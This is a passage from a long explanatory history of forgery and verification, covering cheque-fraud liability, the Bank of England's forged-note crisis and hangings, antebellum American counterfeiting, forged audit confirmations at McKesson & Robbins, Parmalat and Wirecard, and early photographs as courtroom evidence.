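The camera dealer keeps the $4,000. The table assumes that a court gives the dentist 30 days to check the statement, the maximum for this purpose, and that the late report didn't reduce the bank's chance of recovering the earlier money. If the bank was careless too, a court can divide the $9,000 between the bank and the dentist. A customer who takes more than a year to report a forged signature loses the claim even against a careless bank.

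The rule puts each part of the loss on someone who could have done something about it. It also lets people trust cheques even if some forgeries go undetected. If one cheque in 100,000 were forged and the average forgery cost the bank $2,000, fraud would cost the bank 2 cents per cheque. Having a clerk inspect every signature at 50 cents each would cost 25 times as much. Even if the clerk never missed a forgery, inspection would be worth paying for only on cheques above $50,000. US law reflects this reasoning and lets a bank that processes cheques by machine meet its duty of care without having a person look at each one.

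This works only while forgery is rare. If forgeries became a hundred times as common, the loss by the same calculation would be $2 per cheque, and the bank would have to charge more, verify more or stop offering cheques.

### Cheque fraud today

US banks filed more than 680,000 reports of suspected cheque fraud in 2022, up from about 350,000 in 2021, according to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, a bureau of the US Treasury. The increase came while people were writing fewer cheques. In a survey by the Association for Financial Professionals, 63% of organisations said they had faced actual or attempted cheque fraud in 2024.

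Much of this fraud involves no forgery of the account holder's signature. The Treasury bureau studied reports covering six months of 2023 that linked $688 million to cheques stolen from the mail. Thieves had altered 44% of the stolen cheques, often by washing off the ink and writing in a new name or amount, and had used 26% as models for counterfeits. Unlike a digital signature, a handwritten signature or wax seal does not depend on the wording of the document, so the signature on a washed cheque is still genuine.

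The bank that accepts a cheque for deposit guarantees to the paying bank that nobody has altered it, so it usually bears the loss on a washed cheque, while the paying bank normally bears the loss on a counterfeit. Banks now exchange images and often destroy the paper, which can make it impossible to tell which kind of fraud took place. Under a federal rule in force since 2019, courts presume alteration in such disputes unless the evidence shows otherwise, so the loss usually falls on the bank that accepted the deposit.

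A business can prevent many of these payments through a service called positive pay. It sends its bank a list of the cheques it has written, with each cheque's number, amount and sometimes payee. The bank compares incoming cheques with the list and asks the business about any that don't match. This is a form of source confirmation, and it works however good the forged signature is. Positive pay fails if a dishonest employee can add entries to the list, and a list without payees won't reveal a changed name.

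Positive pay can also move the loss back to the customer, because some banks' contracts make a business that declines the service responsible for any fraud the service would have stopped. In 2010 a federal court in Minnesota enforced such a term after Schultz Foods, which had declined the service, lost about $154,000 to an altered cheque. A contract can't excuse a bank's failure to use ordinary care, but customers may find that failure hard to prove.

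Customers who do everything right may still wait weeks for their money while the banks investigate, and other payments can bounce in the meantime. People who rarely read their statements, perhaps because they are ill or elderly, are the most likely to miss the deadlines.

The rule is least helpful to someone who deposits a fake cheque for a stranger. In a common scam, the stranger sends the victim a $3,000 cheque and asks them to forward $2,500 to somebody else. The victim's bank usually has to make the money available within days, before it knows whether the cheque is good. If the paying bank spots the forgery in time and returns the cheque, the victim's bank takes back the $3,000, and the victim loses the $2,500 they forwarded.

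## Counterfeit banknotes

A banknote may pass between many strangers before anyone shows it to the issuer, whereas a forged cheque eventually reaches a bank, which can ask its customer about it. Each person who accepts a banknote has to judge it by eye, often in a few seconds. Whoever is holding a fake when somebody notices normally bears the loss.

### The Bank of England's small notes

Early in 1797, rumours of a French invasion led so many people to exchange their banknotes for gold that the government ordered the Bank of England to stop paying out gold. Coins became scarce, so the Bank issued notes for £1 and £2. Its smallest note until then had been £5, worth more than £500 today, as Adam explains in *Inimitable notes* (2023), a history published by the Bank. Many people who now had to use paper money had never handled it before, and some could not read it.

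The new notes were easy to copy. The Bank printed them in black ink on one side of the paper, and a clerk added a number and a signature by hand. It often re-engraved worn plates to save time, so genuine notes differed from one another and a forger's small mistakes did not stand out. *The Bank Restriction Act (1797) and Banknote Forgery* (Crosby, 2013) describes a trial at which the Bank's own engraver said he could swear a £2 note was a forgery only because of a single mark that changed every month.

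*Taking Money from Strangers* (Barker and Green, 2021) cites a count by the historian Randall McGowen of 259,369 forged notes returned to the Bank between 1797 and 1824. The true number of forgeries was probably higher, because people had little reason to hand them in. The Bank kept any forged note it received and gave the holder only a ticket describing it, according to an 1821 pamphlet by Charles Lyne, quoted by the economist George Selgin in an article for the Cato Institute. A shopkeeper who found a forged note in the till could hand it in and lose a pound, or spend it and risk prosecution.

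In November 1817 a stranger bought a quarter pound of tea from William King, a grocer in Chelsea, and paid with a £1 note. King's wife scolded him for giving change to someone they didn't know. He answered that the note looked good because it had the watermark. The men's behaviour gave them away. King heard whistling outside, followed it and found his customer with two other men, and he learned that the greengrocer next door had also just sold tea for a pound note. The customer, Stephen Clifton, was sentenced to fourteen years' transportation to Australia.

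Shopkeepers often checked the customer as well as the note. They asked for a name and address and wrote them on the back of the note, which gave a rough record of where it had come from. An address was easy to invent, though. In 68% of the London trials that Barker and Green studied, witnesses said the customer had claimed to live nearby. Trial records can't show how many forgers were put off by being asked.

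### Prosecutions and executions

Forging a Bank of England note had carried the death penalty since 1697, and knowingly passing one since 1725. The Bank used its own solicitors and investigators to prosecute more than 2,000 people during the crisis and its aftermath, according to the London Record Society's *Prisoners' Letters to the Bank of England, 1781-1827* (2007).

The Bank's directors worried about sending too many people to the gallows. In 1801 their solicitors drafted a law that made possessing forged notes a separate crime, punishable by fourteen years' transportation. The Bank could then offer to drop the capital charge if the prisoner pleaded guilty to possession. Mary England took this offer in 1814 and spent nine months in Newgate prison with her four children, waiting for a ship. The Bank paid her 10s. 6d. a week for most of that time. From 1804 to 1834, banknote trials at the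 Old Bailey, London's main criminal court, led to 126 death sentences and 565 sentences of transportation.

Nobody knows exactly how many people were hanged for banknote offences. Adam reports that courts sentenced more than 300 people to death for them between 1797 and 1817. An article from Charles Dickens's magazine *Household Words*, reproduced by Dickens Journals Online, gives "upwards of three hundred executions" for the same period, but this seems to confuse death sentences with hangings, and many condemned prisoners were not hanged. The Bank compiled thorough statistics on trials but kept none on executions. McGowen (2007), in *Managing the Gallows*, thinks it wanted to avoid seeming to decide who died. Sir James Mackintosh, a member of Parliament who campaigned against the hangings, put their number at fifty for the three years before January 1819.

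By 1818 some jurors were resisting. *Acquittals for one pound notes*, from William Godwin's Diary, describes an Old Bailey trial that December in which the jury found two men guilty of using a forged £1 note but added that it did not believe the main evidence against them. The judge told it to acquit. This is only one case, and the overall figures are hard to interpret. *Household Words* counted 160 acquittals in 870 prosecutions up to 1817, or 18%. But many defendants had pleaded guilty, and the politician Henry Brougham later told Parliament that the Bank brought only cases it felt sure of winning. Both would have hidden some of the jurors' reluctance to convict.

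The executions did not stop the forgery. Crosby gives 142 prosecutions for 1817, and *Household Words* counted 128 in the first three months of 1818 alone. In January 1819, an official inquiry reported a likely reason. It concluded that most of the forged small notes came from very few printing plates, made in one part of the country by skilled, well-funded people. The authorities hardly ever caught these forgers, and instead caught the poor, often illiterate people who bought the notes cheaply and spent them.

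The punishment was already death, but the forgers who controlled the supply of notes had almost no chance of being caught. Hanging a woman who had passed two of their notes removed only one customer, whom they could replace. The inquiry therefore suggested a very large reward for convicting a forger. The London Record Society's volume credits the prosecutions with preventing something worse, and it may be right, since nobody can say how many forged notes there would have been without them.

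### The search for a note nobody could copy

The inquiry's main task was to find a better banknote. Its seven members included the naturalist Joseph Banks and the chemist William Hyde Wollaston. The Bank showed them 108 designs it had already considered, copies its engravers had made to test those designs, and about seventy kinds of experimental paper. About seventy people also sent in ideas. In their report, printed in Hansard's record for 22 January 1819, the members judged nine proposals worth close attention and put their hopes in one.

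Many ingenious designs failed because the Bank needed at least fifty plates in use at once, all producing notes that looked the same. The inquiry also refused to rely on any process that was safe only while it stayed secret.

Its larger worry was how people would use a new note. The public often accepted "very miserable imitations", so finer engraving might go unnoticed. A distinctive mark could do harm if forgers learned to copy it, because people would look for the mark and stop examining the rest of the note, much as King had done with his watermark.

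Mackintosh was astonished that the inquiry treated carelessness as an obstacle. According to Hansard for 28 January 1819, he argued that any solution had to allow for carelessness, and that a security mark was useless unless a careless person would notice it at a glance. Courtenay, a member of the inquiry, pointed out that inventors made a similar mistake. They assumed that nobody could copy their notes without their expensive machinery, but a forger needed only an inferior copy that would still pass. A note's security therefore depends on the cost of making the cheapest fake that a busy shopkeeper will accept.

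The last serious candidate came from the printers Applegath and Cowper. It had several colours and intricate geometric patterns, and its back was a perfect mirror image of its front. British Notes' *The Search for the Inimitable Note* describes how their machine printed the design onto a leather pad and then pressed the paper between the plate and the pad, so that both sides lined up. In September 1821 the Bank's engraver made a convincing copy, and the Bank ended the project. According to Hansard, a member of Parliament recalled on 15 August 1833 that an engraver had imitated the inquiry's supposedly inimitable note in only two days.

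The Bank sensibly paid its own engravers to try to forge each design, which exposed weak notes before the public had to rely on them. But it may have set the standard too high. In 1819 the Society of Arts, which ran its own inquiry, recommended combining several improvements, without success. *The Society versus Forgery*, from the Society's successor, the RSA, complains that the Bank pursued a perfect solution at the expense of useful ones. A note that merely doubled the forgers' costs might have saved lives, although the inquiry's members thought that at least as many people as before would soon be able to forge any new design that was easy to copy.

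In the end the Bank kept its plain design and improved the paper. A papermaker called William Brewer created a watermark of waved lines that was too complex and costly for most forgers to copy. A good security feature is expensive to imitate but easy to check, and people could check this one by holding the note up to the light.

The issuer also has an advantage of scale. Suppose a security feature requires a machine that costs £2 million. A central bank that prints a billion notes pays 0.2p per note for the machine. A forger who hopes to pass 20,000 fake £20 notes would pay £100 per note, five times its face value. The advantage disappears if a cheap printer can produce a note that looks similar enough to pass in a dim shop.

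### The return to gold

The Bank resumed full payment in gold in May 1821 and replaced its £1 and £2 notes with gold coins called sovereigns. *Household Words* called this "the true expedient" after hangings and costly banknote designs had both failed to stop forgery.

There is good evidence that withdrawing small notes worked. McGowen found that the Bank stopped prosecuting people for possessing forged notes in 1821 and revived the charge only when it issued small notes again, bringing four cases in 1826 and one in 1829. Larger notes could still be forged, and they made up almost half of the notes described in the trials Barker and Green studied. But people who handled £5 notes had more reason to examine them and were more likely to know what they should look like.

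Withdrawing the £1 note was mostly a retreat, because nobody had found a way to make it safe for people who had rarely seen one. Mackintosh had said in 1819 that withdrawal was the only real answer. But forgery doesn't seem to have been the deciding factor. Crosby attributes the return to gold to inflation and the national debt. The return was also possible only because the Bank now had enough gold, which it had lacked in 1797. A government that needs paper money can't solve forgery this way.

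### Ten thousand American designs

Before the Civil War, the United States federal government issued almost no paper money, and state-chartered banks printed their own. The number of issuers grew from about 250 in 1815 to 1,562 by 1860, and each chose its own pictures, colours and sizes, as the historian Stephen Mihm describes in *Accept No Imitations* (Commonplace, 2004), an essay that preceded his book *A Nation of Counterfeiters* (2007). By the late 1850s more than 10,000 kinds of note were in use. Their pictures included Poseidon, Santa Claus and the showman P. T. Barnum.

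A merchant in New Orleans who had never seen a genuine note from a small Massachusetts bank could not tell it from a fake, so the note's appearance was almost no evidence either way (a likelihood ratio close to 1). Forgers exploited this with methods that required little skill at copying. Some printed notes that looked nothing like the named bank's real ones, or invented a bank altogether. Others changed the bank's name or raised the amount on genuine notes.

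Skilled copying became easier too. Banknote engravers had learned to duplicate steel plates exactly, and criminals could sometimes obtain copies of genuine plates. Photography then gave counterfeiters another way to reproduce a note.

From the 1830s publishers sold merchants counterfeit detectors, pamphlets that helped them identify bad notes. More than eighty appeared, according to The Historic New Orleans Collection's *A Nation of Counterfeiters*. A merchant could look up the bank on a doubtful note and compare the note with the descriptions. The pamphlets gave thousands of shops the benefit of experts' work, but a list of known fakes is always behind the forgers, so it could not warn the first people who received a new fake. A merchant with last month's edition had even less protection. Positive pay works better for cheques because the bank has a list of the genuine ones, but no merchant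 could have had such a list for every banknote in the country.

Mihm blames the variety of notes for the amount of counterfeiting. Selgin disagrees and points to Scotland, where several banks issued notes without a comparable problem. Competing banks there regularly sent each other's notes back for payment, so fakes soon reached trained staff. In a pamphlet, Lyne put total losses from forged Scottish notes at no more than £500 for 1815 to 1820. Lyne also wrote that England's small provincial banks would honour two or three hundred pounds of forgeries rather than alarm the public, which gave them a strong reason to hunt down the forgers. American laws prevented banks from building national branch networks, so notes could circulate for a long time without an expert seeing them.

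Lyne was arguing for more competition in banking, and Selgin admits that evidence of any kind is scarce. But the English crisis supports part of the objection. The Bank of England's notes were far less varied than America's, and forgers still copied them in enormous numbers. With fewer designs, ordinary people can learn what a real note looks like, but the note isn't necessarily hard to copy and doesn't reach an expert any sooner.

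### Was a third of the money fake?

Histories of American money often state that at least a third of it was once counterfeit. Nigh's *Follow the money* (2013), a post for the US National Archives, gives an estimate of "more than 1/3" for the years before the Civil War. The National Archives' *What's in your wallet?* (2010) states that one bill in three was fake by the end of the war. These are different claims, because the federal government started issuing its own notes during the war.

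Fred Reed, who writes about the history of paper money, traced the claim to publications of the Secret Service and to its first chief, William P. Wood. In a column excerpted in The E-Sylum's *Fred Reed on the Big Lie About Counterfeiting in the U.S* (2011), he accuses Wood of exaggerating the problem he inherited to excuse his failure to solve it. Reed's tone is furious, but Wood did have a motive to exaggerate. Wood can't be the only source of high estimates, though. Mihm reports contemporary guesses of a tenth, a quarter and even a half, a range that suggests nobody had counted. Early American Crime's *Counterfeiting in the Early United States*, a review of Mihm's book, describes such figures as probably exaggerated.

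The closest thing to a count is an 1862 estimate, which listed 5,902 kinds of bogus note and found that forgers had targeted the notes of all but 100 of 1,300 banks. If there were 10,000 kinds of genuine note, fakes made up about 37% of all kinds. The claim of "more than a third" may have arisen this way, though there is no evidence that it did. The share of kinds is also a poor guide to the share of money that was fake, because one kind of fake might exist in a dozen copies and a genuine note in tens of thousands. Counterfeiting was clearly common, but no good evidence supports the one-third figure.

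### One national currency

Congress authorised a national paper currency, known as greenbacks, in 1862, mainly to fund the North's war effort. New "national banks" could also issue notes in standard designs, and in 1865 Congress passed a 10% tax on state banknotes that made issuing them unprofitable. A few designs that people saw every day soon replaced the thousands used before.

The government also founded the Secret Service in 1865 to pursue counterfeiters. It arrested more than 200 people in its first year, according to a historian cited in WETA's *When the Secret Service Was Only Interested in Money* (2020). But Reed maintains that Wood made no visible difference to the supply of fakes. The Bank of England's experience is a reason not to judge such a campaign by the number of arrests.

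Over the longer term, counterfeiting fell sharply. A government survey in 1911 concluded that one dollar in 100,000 of paper money was counterfeit, according to Early American Crime. Mihm gives the Secret Service much of the credit. Its effect is hard to separate from that of the new currency, but the two probably helped each other. Police could concentrate on forgers of a few designs, and a national force could follow them across state lines, which no single bank had much reason to do.

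The change had drawbacks. The old system had supplied a growing country with plenty of credit, and Mihm thinks it worked fairly well despite the fakes. A single currency also gives all forgers the same notes to copy, and a successful copy can be spent anywhere in the country.

Cheap scanners and colour printers made counterfeiting a problem again in the 1990s. The US Treasury responded by redesigning its notes with colour-changing ink and other features, at about two cents per note. It introduced the changes slowly to avoid shaking public confidence in the currency. Mihm warns that the most dangerous fake is one that copies a feature the public believes nobody can copy. Members of the 1819 inquiry had the same fear.

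### Payments that check a record

A shop that takes an electronic payment has no banknote to check. Suppose a customer with £50 in the bank pays a baker £20 by card. The baker's terminal sends a request to the customer's bank, which checks the account, approves the payment and reduces the available balance to £30. If someone with a copy of the card then tries to spend £40 at another shop, the bank refuses. With banknotes, both shops could accept copies of the same £20 note, since neither would know that the other had received one.

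Card payment applies source confirmation to every purchase, at a speed and cost that were impossible in 1797. The baker needs no skill at spotting fakes, and a perfect imitation of a card buys nothing if the account behind it is empty. But the system requires a working connection and a customer with an account. The bank also learns where its customers shop, which a banknote's issuer does not.

Fraud moves to other parts of the system. A thief can use stolen card details or trick the account holder into approving a payment, and the bank may then correctly record a transaction the customer never wanted. Everyone also has to trust the bank's record and be able to tell whether a message about it really came from the bank.

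## Forged bank letters in company accounts

An auditor who asks a bank how much money a company has must be sure that the reply came from the bank. For most of the twentieth century, banks replied by post, and some of the largest frauds in business history relied on forged letters.

### What an auditor checks

A company's managers prepare its accounts, which list what it owns, owes and earns. An outside accountant, called an auditor, then gives investors and lenders an opinion on whether the accounts are reliable. Nobody can examine every transaction of a large company, so auditors test a sample. To check a sale, they might look for the customer's order, the invoice, the shipping note and the payment.

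A company's invoices, orders and shipping notes are good for exposing careless bookkeeping or a thieving clerk, who usually can't alter the shipping records as well as the till. They are weak evidence against the people in charge, because a chief executive who can have a false invoice made can also have a false order and shipping note made to match.

Auditors therefore also use source confirmation. They write to the banks that hold the company's money, the customers who owe it money and the warehouses that store its goods. Accountants call both the request and the reply a confirmation.

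### McKesson & Robbins

Philip Musica, who had convictions for fraud, was president of McKesson & Robbins, a large American drug company, under the name F. Donald Coster. Two of his brothers worked at the company under false names, and a third ran a set of sham firms outside it. Together they invented a trade in crude drugs. On paper, five Canadian suppliers sold drugs to the company and stored them, an agent, W. W. Smith & Company, sold them abroad, and a private bank in Montreal, Manning & Company, handled the money.

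The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, published its findings in 1940, reprinted in its *Accounting Series Releases* (1968). According to the SEC, the company's 1937 accounts showed assets of more than $87 million, of which about $19 million did not exist. The false items were $10 million of inventory, $9 million owed by customers and $75,000 in cash.

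The auditors, Price, Waterhouse & Co., asked outsiders about the stock. The American Institute of Accountants (1939) told its members that confirmations from the five suppliers came by post directly to the auditors' offices. These confirmations appear to have been forged. The customers were real foreign companies, although they had never bought the drugs. The auditors discussed writing to them, but Coster asked them not to, and they agreed, partly because the records showed these customers paying their bills.

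Letters to the customers would probably have exposed the fraud. After the collapse, investigators sent four Scottish firms demands for more than £23,000. The firms denied owing anything and suggested someone had picked their names from a directory, according to the Evening Post's *Extortion Alleged* (1938).

The company's treasurer, Julian Thompson, uncovered the scheme. Time's *My God Daddy* reports that he had become suspicious because the crude drug business showed a profit every year but always put it back into more stock. In 1938 he noticed that the company's insurance did not cover that stock. Coster told him that W. W. Smith handled the insurance. The files contained credit reports, attributed to the agency Dun & Bradstreet, that described Smith as a worldwide trading company with assets of at least $6 million. Thompson went to Dun & Bradstreet, which told him the reports were forgeries.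 Time's *Drug Mystery* reports that he also found the warehouses were only addresses, one of them a stenographer's.

Price Waterhouse had mostly done what the profession then required. Its staff spent 21,000 hours on the 1937 audit, but only about 3% of that time, or roughly 630 hours, on the units where the fraud took place. The firm argued that conspiracies led by a company's president were too rare to justify the extra work needed to catch them. The SEC answered that checking every transaction would only have shown the same staff more of the same false documents. It wanted auditors to examine evidence outside the company's files.

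Checking stock in person and writing to customers who owed money were optional for auditors until 1939, when the accounting profession made both normal practice. A stock check would have been especially useful at McKesson & Robbins before mid-1935, when the company's nonexistent drugs were supposedly in its own Connecticut plant.

### Parmalat

Parmalat, an Italian dairy company, borrowed heavily in the 1990s to buy businesses around the world, and many of them lost money. Its founder, Calisto Tanzi, also diverted company funds to his family's travel firms. Storelli's *Corporate Governance Failures* describes how managers hid the losses by recording invented deals through a Cayman Islands subsidiary called Bonlat. One was a sale of 300,000 tons of powdered milk to Cuba, about 27 kg for every person on the island.

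Parmalat's managers invented a bank account to hold the company's imaginary profits. Fausto Tonna, the finance chief, testified that they picked Bank of America at random and made the account documents with a scanner, a computer and a printer. According to the SEC's *Parmalat Finanziaria S.p.A*, the account supposedly contained €3.95 billion in cash and securities at the end of 2002.

Bonlat's auditor was the Italian member of Grant Thornton, an international network of accounting firms. It prepared a request for Bank of America to confirm the balances, but American Banker's *A Banker's Roadmap to the Parmalat Scandal* found it unclear whether the auditor posted the request or let Parmalat's subsidiary do so. The bank said it never received the request. Three months later a reply appeared on the bank's stationery, dated 6 March 2003. It listed accounts worth about $4.7 billion in total and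 had the signature of a real employee at the bank's New York office, who said she had never signed it.

Some investors had already wondered why a company with so much cash kept borrowing at high interest rates. In October 2003 Deloitte, Parmalat's main auditor, refused to approve the group's accounts because it could not get enough information about an investment fund that supposedly held Parmalat money. The Italian market regulator then pressed Grant Thornton to check the bank account. This time the request reached the bank, which, according to Accountancy Age's *Auditor caught up in Parmalat black hole*, replied that it had no account for Bonlat and that the March letter was false. Parmalat went bankrupt within weeks. Its new accountants found debts of €14.3 billion, almost eight times what the company had declared.

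The forged letter may not have fooled everyone who handled it. Ferrarini and Giudici (2005), in *Financial Scandals and the Role of Private Enforcement*, report suspicions that Grant Thornton's Italian partners had arranged the frauds themselves, which the partners denied. If the suspicions were right, the letter was meant to reassure Deloitte, the lenders and anyone else who later looked at the file.

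Grant Thornton expelled its Italian firm from the network. In 2006 a European Union directive made a group's main auditor fully responsible for the audit of the group's combined accounts, so it could no longer blame another firm for the audit of an offshore subsidiary. Tanzi received a ten-year prison sentence, and Bank of America agreed to a $100 million settlement with Parmalat in 2009, according to JURIST's *Parmalat and Bank of America reach $100 million settlement* (2009). An Italian appeal court did not acquit former managers of the bank's Milan branch until January 2026, according to Nossaman, a law firm that worked for one of the defendants.

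### Wirecard

Wirecard, a German payments company, told investors that partner firms in Asia processed payments on its behalf. Much of the profit was supposedly in escrow accounts, where an outside trustee holds money for others. Wirecard's auditor, EY, therefore needed confirmation from the trustee.

In February 2016 EY asked Citadelle, a small accounting and company-services firm in Singapore, to confirm Wirecard's balances. Prosecutors said Jan Marsalek, Wirecard's chief operating officer, then sent suggested wording to R. Shanmugaratnam, a director of Citadelle, who put it on the firm's letterhead and emailed three letters straight to EY on 29 March (Alkhatib, 2025, *Prosecution calls for up to 10 years' jail for S'porean*). They said EY acknowledged the letters the same day, and that each gave a balance of at least €30 million, though Citadelle did not hold the money.

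The letters came from Citadelle, the firm EY had asked, on its own letterhead, and only the balances were false. Citadelle issued 13 such letters by April 2018, covering more than €1.1 billion, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Two Individuals Convicted And Sentenced For Falsification Of Accounts* (2026).

Wirecard's managers later also used forged bank documents. Oliver Bellenhaus, who ran a Wirecard subsidiary in Dubai, told judges in Munich that he made fake bank statements and confirmations on Citadelle's behalf. Citadelle then sent them to EY, according to The Irish Times' *EY came close to uncovering Wirecard fraud in 2016* (2023).

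By 2020, €1.9 billion of Wirecard's money was supposedly in two banks in the Philippines. That April the accounting firm KPMG, which Wirecard had hired to investigate press reports of fraud, said it could not verify the balances. Silicon Canals reports that in June both banks said the documents naming them were fraudulent and carried forged signatures of their officers. The country's central bank found no evidence that the money had ever entered its financial system. The missing money was about a quarter of Wirecard's reported assets, and the company filed for insolvency on 25 June.

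Germany responded in 2021 by giving its financial regulator more power to investigate company accounts and raising the caps on auditors' liability for mistakes. It also required listed companies to change their audit firm at least every ten years.

### How a confirmation fails

To confirm a bank balance safely, an auditor finds the bank's address from an independent source, sends the request directly to the bank and receives the reply directly from it. The company only gives the bank permission to reply. A dishonest manager who takes over any one of the auditor's steps can defeat the check.

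| Step | What should happen | How a manager can capture it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the address | The auditor looks it up independently | Supply an accomplice's address | McKesson's suppliers |
| Sending the request | The auditor sends it | Offer to post it, then keep it | Possibly Parmalat |
| Answering | An independent party checks its own records | Recruit someone willing to lie | Wirecard's trustee |
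| Receiving the reply | It goes straight to the auditor | Supply a forged reply | Parmalat |

False addresses were already cheap in 1939, when a New York accountant warned in the American Institute of Accountants' *Members’ Comments on the McKesson & Robbins Case* that an impressive mailing address could cost as little as $2 a month. The carpet-cleaning company ZZZZ Best, which collapsed in 1987, reportedly changed the addresses as well as the figures on real bank statements. Its auditors wrote to those addresses and received the confirmations they expected. This account, quoted in *Technology to fool auditors from colored pens to computer scanners*, comes from a founder of a company that sells electronic confirmations, so he had a reason to emphasise the weaknesses of paper ones.

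A similar trick may work by email. In August 2025 lenders led by HPS Investment Partners, part of the asset manager BlackRock, alleged in a lawsuit that a group of telecoms companies had borrowed more than $500 million against fake invoices. The Wall Street Journal reported that the lenders had verified invoices using emails supposedly from customers, and that these emails came from web domains imitating those of real companies. The group's owner disputes the allegations.

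An auditor can prevent most of this by looking up the bank's address and handling the correspondence itself. Neither step would have exposed Citadelle's letters. The Singapore court found that Shanmugaratnam issued them to keep his business relationship with Wirecard's managers and their associate James O'Sullivan, whose companies were Citadelle's clients. A small trustee may depend on the people it vouches for, whereas a large bank with millions of customers has little to gain from lying for one of them.

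Further letters from the same trustee add almost no evidence, just as the second forged bank statement added almost none for the lender. The auditor could have run a better test by asking which bank held the escrow money and then writing to that bank, which had its own records. Even an honest reply would not show whether the company had borrowed the money for a few days, as the loan applicant had borrowed from a friend.

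### The new US standard and electronic confirmations

In September 2023, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates auditors of companies listed in the US, adopted a standard, AS 2310, that is stricter about cash. The PCAOB says it applies to audits of financial years ending on or after 15 June 2025. The previous standard, which was more than thirty years old, normally required auditors to write to customers who owed the company money, but had no equivalent requirement for cash.

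Under the new standard, an auditor must confirm cash held by third parties or get reliable evidence by directly accessing an outside source's records (Federal Register, 2023). For example, an auditor might log in to the bank's system. A bank statement downloaded and emailed by the company would not count as direct access, because someone at the company could have edited it.

The standard also limits negative confirmations, which are letters that ask for a reply only if the stated balance is wrong. According to King & Spalding's *PCAOB Adopts New Standard for the Auditor’s Use of Confirmation* (2023), these can't be enough evidence by themselves. A fraudster could easily defeat them, since an auditor who sent a letter to an empty office would take the lack of a reply as agreement.

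Electronic confirmation services replace the letters with a website. On a service such as Confirmation.com, the auditor enters the account details and the company approves the request online. The service then sends the request to a bank department it has already verified, whose staff check their records and answer the auditor on the website. After approving the request, the company doesn't handle it or the reply, and it can't choose where the request is sent. Malloy recommended the service as safer and faster than letters, and gave Parmalat's forgery as an example of a fraud it could prevent.

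A confirmation service would probably have prevented that forgery, but the service must verify its members well. If a fraudster registers a sham bank, auditors may trust its replies more than they would trust a letter. AS 2310 therefore requires auditors to examine the service's safeguards and whether the audited company could override them. Some small or foreign banks may not belong to any service, and a trustee like Citadelle could enter a false balance on a website as easily as in a letter.

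### When the company pays the auditor

A company usually chooses and pays its own auditor, which creates a conflict of interest. The same conflict arises when AI developers pay for outside audits. At McKesson, Coster or his comptroller hired Price Waterhouse by letter each year, and most of the directors had no part in it. The SEC recommended that shareholders elect the auditor and that a committee of directors from outside management arrange the audit. Such committees are now standard at large listed companies, but they may not be independent in practice. Parmalat, for example, had one, but Tanzi dominated the board.

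Storelli argues that the partner in charge of an audit may be more willing than the audit firm to cover up for a client, because the partner often works for only one large client. The firm has a reputation to protect, which should matter more to it than any single client. Suppose a partner earns €500,000 a year from one client and notices something odd that has a 2% chance of being fraud. Investigating carries a 20% chance of losing the client, an expected cost of €100,000. If ignoring a real fraud would eventually cost the partner €1 million, ignoring this sign costs €20,000 on average. The partner is better off financially staying quiet, even if investors could lose billions. If the same income came from ten equally valuable clients, the expected cost of investigating would be only €10,000, and the partner would be better off speaking up.

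There is some evidence that fear of losing Parmalat as a client discouraged its auditors from investigating. Deloitte offices abroad warned their Italian colleagues about transactions involving Bonlat and other offshore companies. According to press reports that Storelli cites, the Italian firm did not investigate further and worried that Parmalat might replace it. Banning auditors from selling consulting services to the companies they audit would not have helped, because Parmalat's auditors did not sell it any.

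Changing auditors regularly gives each firm less to lose by challenging a client and brings in someone new to check the accounts. Italy already required a change every nine years, which is why Deloitte replaced Grant Thornton as Parmalat's main auditor in 1999. Parmalat got around the rule by keeping Grant Thornton for most of its offshore companies, including Bonlat. The rule eventually helped, though, because Deloitte refused to approve the accounts four years later.

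The best evidence that the method of payment matters comes from pollution audits. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues changed how audits worked for some factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely than the usual ones to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. Because the researchers made all these changes together, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the payment alone. A pollution reading is also easier to repeat than an audit of a multinational company.

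Heavier penalties could also make auditors more careful. Ferrarini and Giudici found that Italian law was tougher on auditors than American law, but that weak enforcement left them with little to fear. After €1.9 billion was found to be missing at Wirecard, Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 in 2023. It also barred EY's German firm from taking on new audits of listed companies and other businesses of public interest for two years, which may well have cost the firm more than the fine.

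The people behind the Singapore letters received much harsher punishments. In January 2026 a court there sentenced Shanmugaratnam to ten years in prison and O'Sullivan, who had instigated five of the letters, to six and a half. Both plan to appeal. Long sentences give other trustees a reason to answer truthfully, but these came almost ten years after the first false letter.

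## Photographs and recordings in court

Photographs seemed to offer evidence that didn't depend on anyone's honesty, because light made the picture. American judges in the nineteenth century disagreed about whether that was true, and courts now have to apply the rules those judges settled on to video that an AI program can make in minutes.

### Spirit photographs and the "dumb witness"

In the 1860s William Mumler sold portraits that showed a pale figure floating near the sitter, and many customers recognised the figure as a dead relative. Experienced photographers watched him work in his studio and could not find the trick, as Diamantis, Sullivan and Alshanetsky (2026) recount in *Deepest Fakes*, a law review article about AI-made recordings.

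The New York authorities charged Mumler with fraud in 1869. At the hearing, photographers described several ways to make a ghost appear in a photograph, such as exposing the same plate twice. The showman P. T. Barnum brought a picture of himself with the ghost of Abraham Lincoln, which a photographer had made to show how easy the faking was. The magistrate suspected a trick but let Mumler go because the prosecution had proved only that such pictures could be faked, not that Mumler had faked his.

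In *The Image of Truth* (1998), the legal scholar Jennifer Mnookin describes two competing views of photography in this period. One was that a photograph copied nature directly. The other was that a person made it, like a drawing, and it could mislead in the same way. The Supreme Court of Georgia took the first view in 1882, when a defendant in a murder case objected to a photograph of the victim's cut throat. The court wrote that it could imagine no "more impartial and truthful witness than the sun".

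Many people already knew that photographs could mislead. In 1861 the writer Oliver Wendell Holmes joked that retouching could take ten years off a lady's portrait. An anonymous 1886 article, *The Photograph as a False Witness*, warned that a photographer could mislead a court just by choosing the lighting, the equipment and where to stand.

The second view mostly won. New York's highest court had held in 1881 that a photograph was the same kind of proof as a painted portrait, so a witness had to testify that it was a good likeness. Under the rule that developed, a witness who knows the scene confirms that the photograph shows it fairly and accurately, and the photograph then illustrates that testimony. Presenting a false photograph this way required a witness who was lying or mistaken, and courts already had ways to deal with both, such as cross-examination and the threat of perjury charges.

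This rule relies on a fiction, though. Suppose a witness to a car crash vouches for a photograph of the junction, and a juror notices skid marks that the witness never mentioned. The witness has confirmed only the general scene, but the juror will probably treat the skid marks as fact too.

### Footage that nobody saw being made

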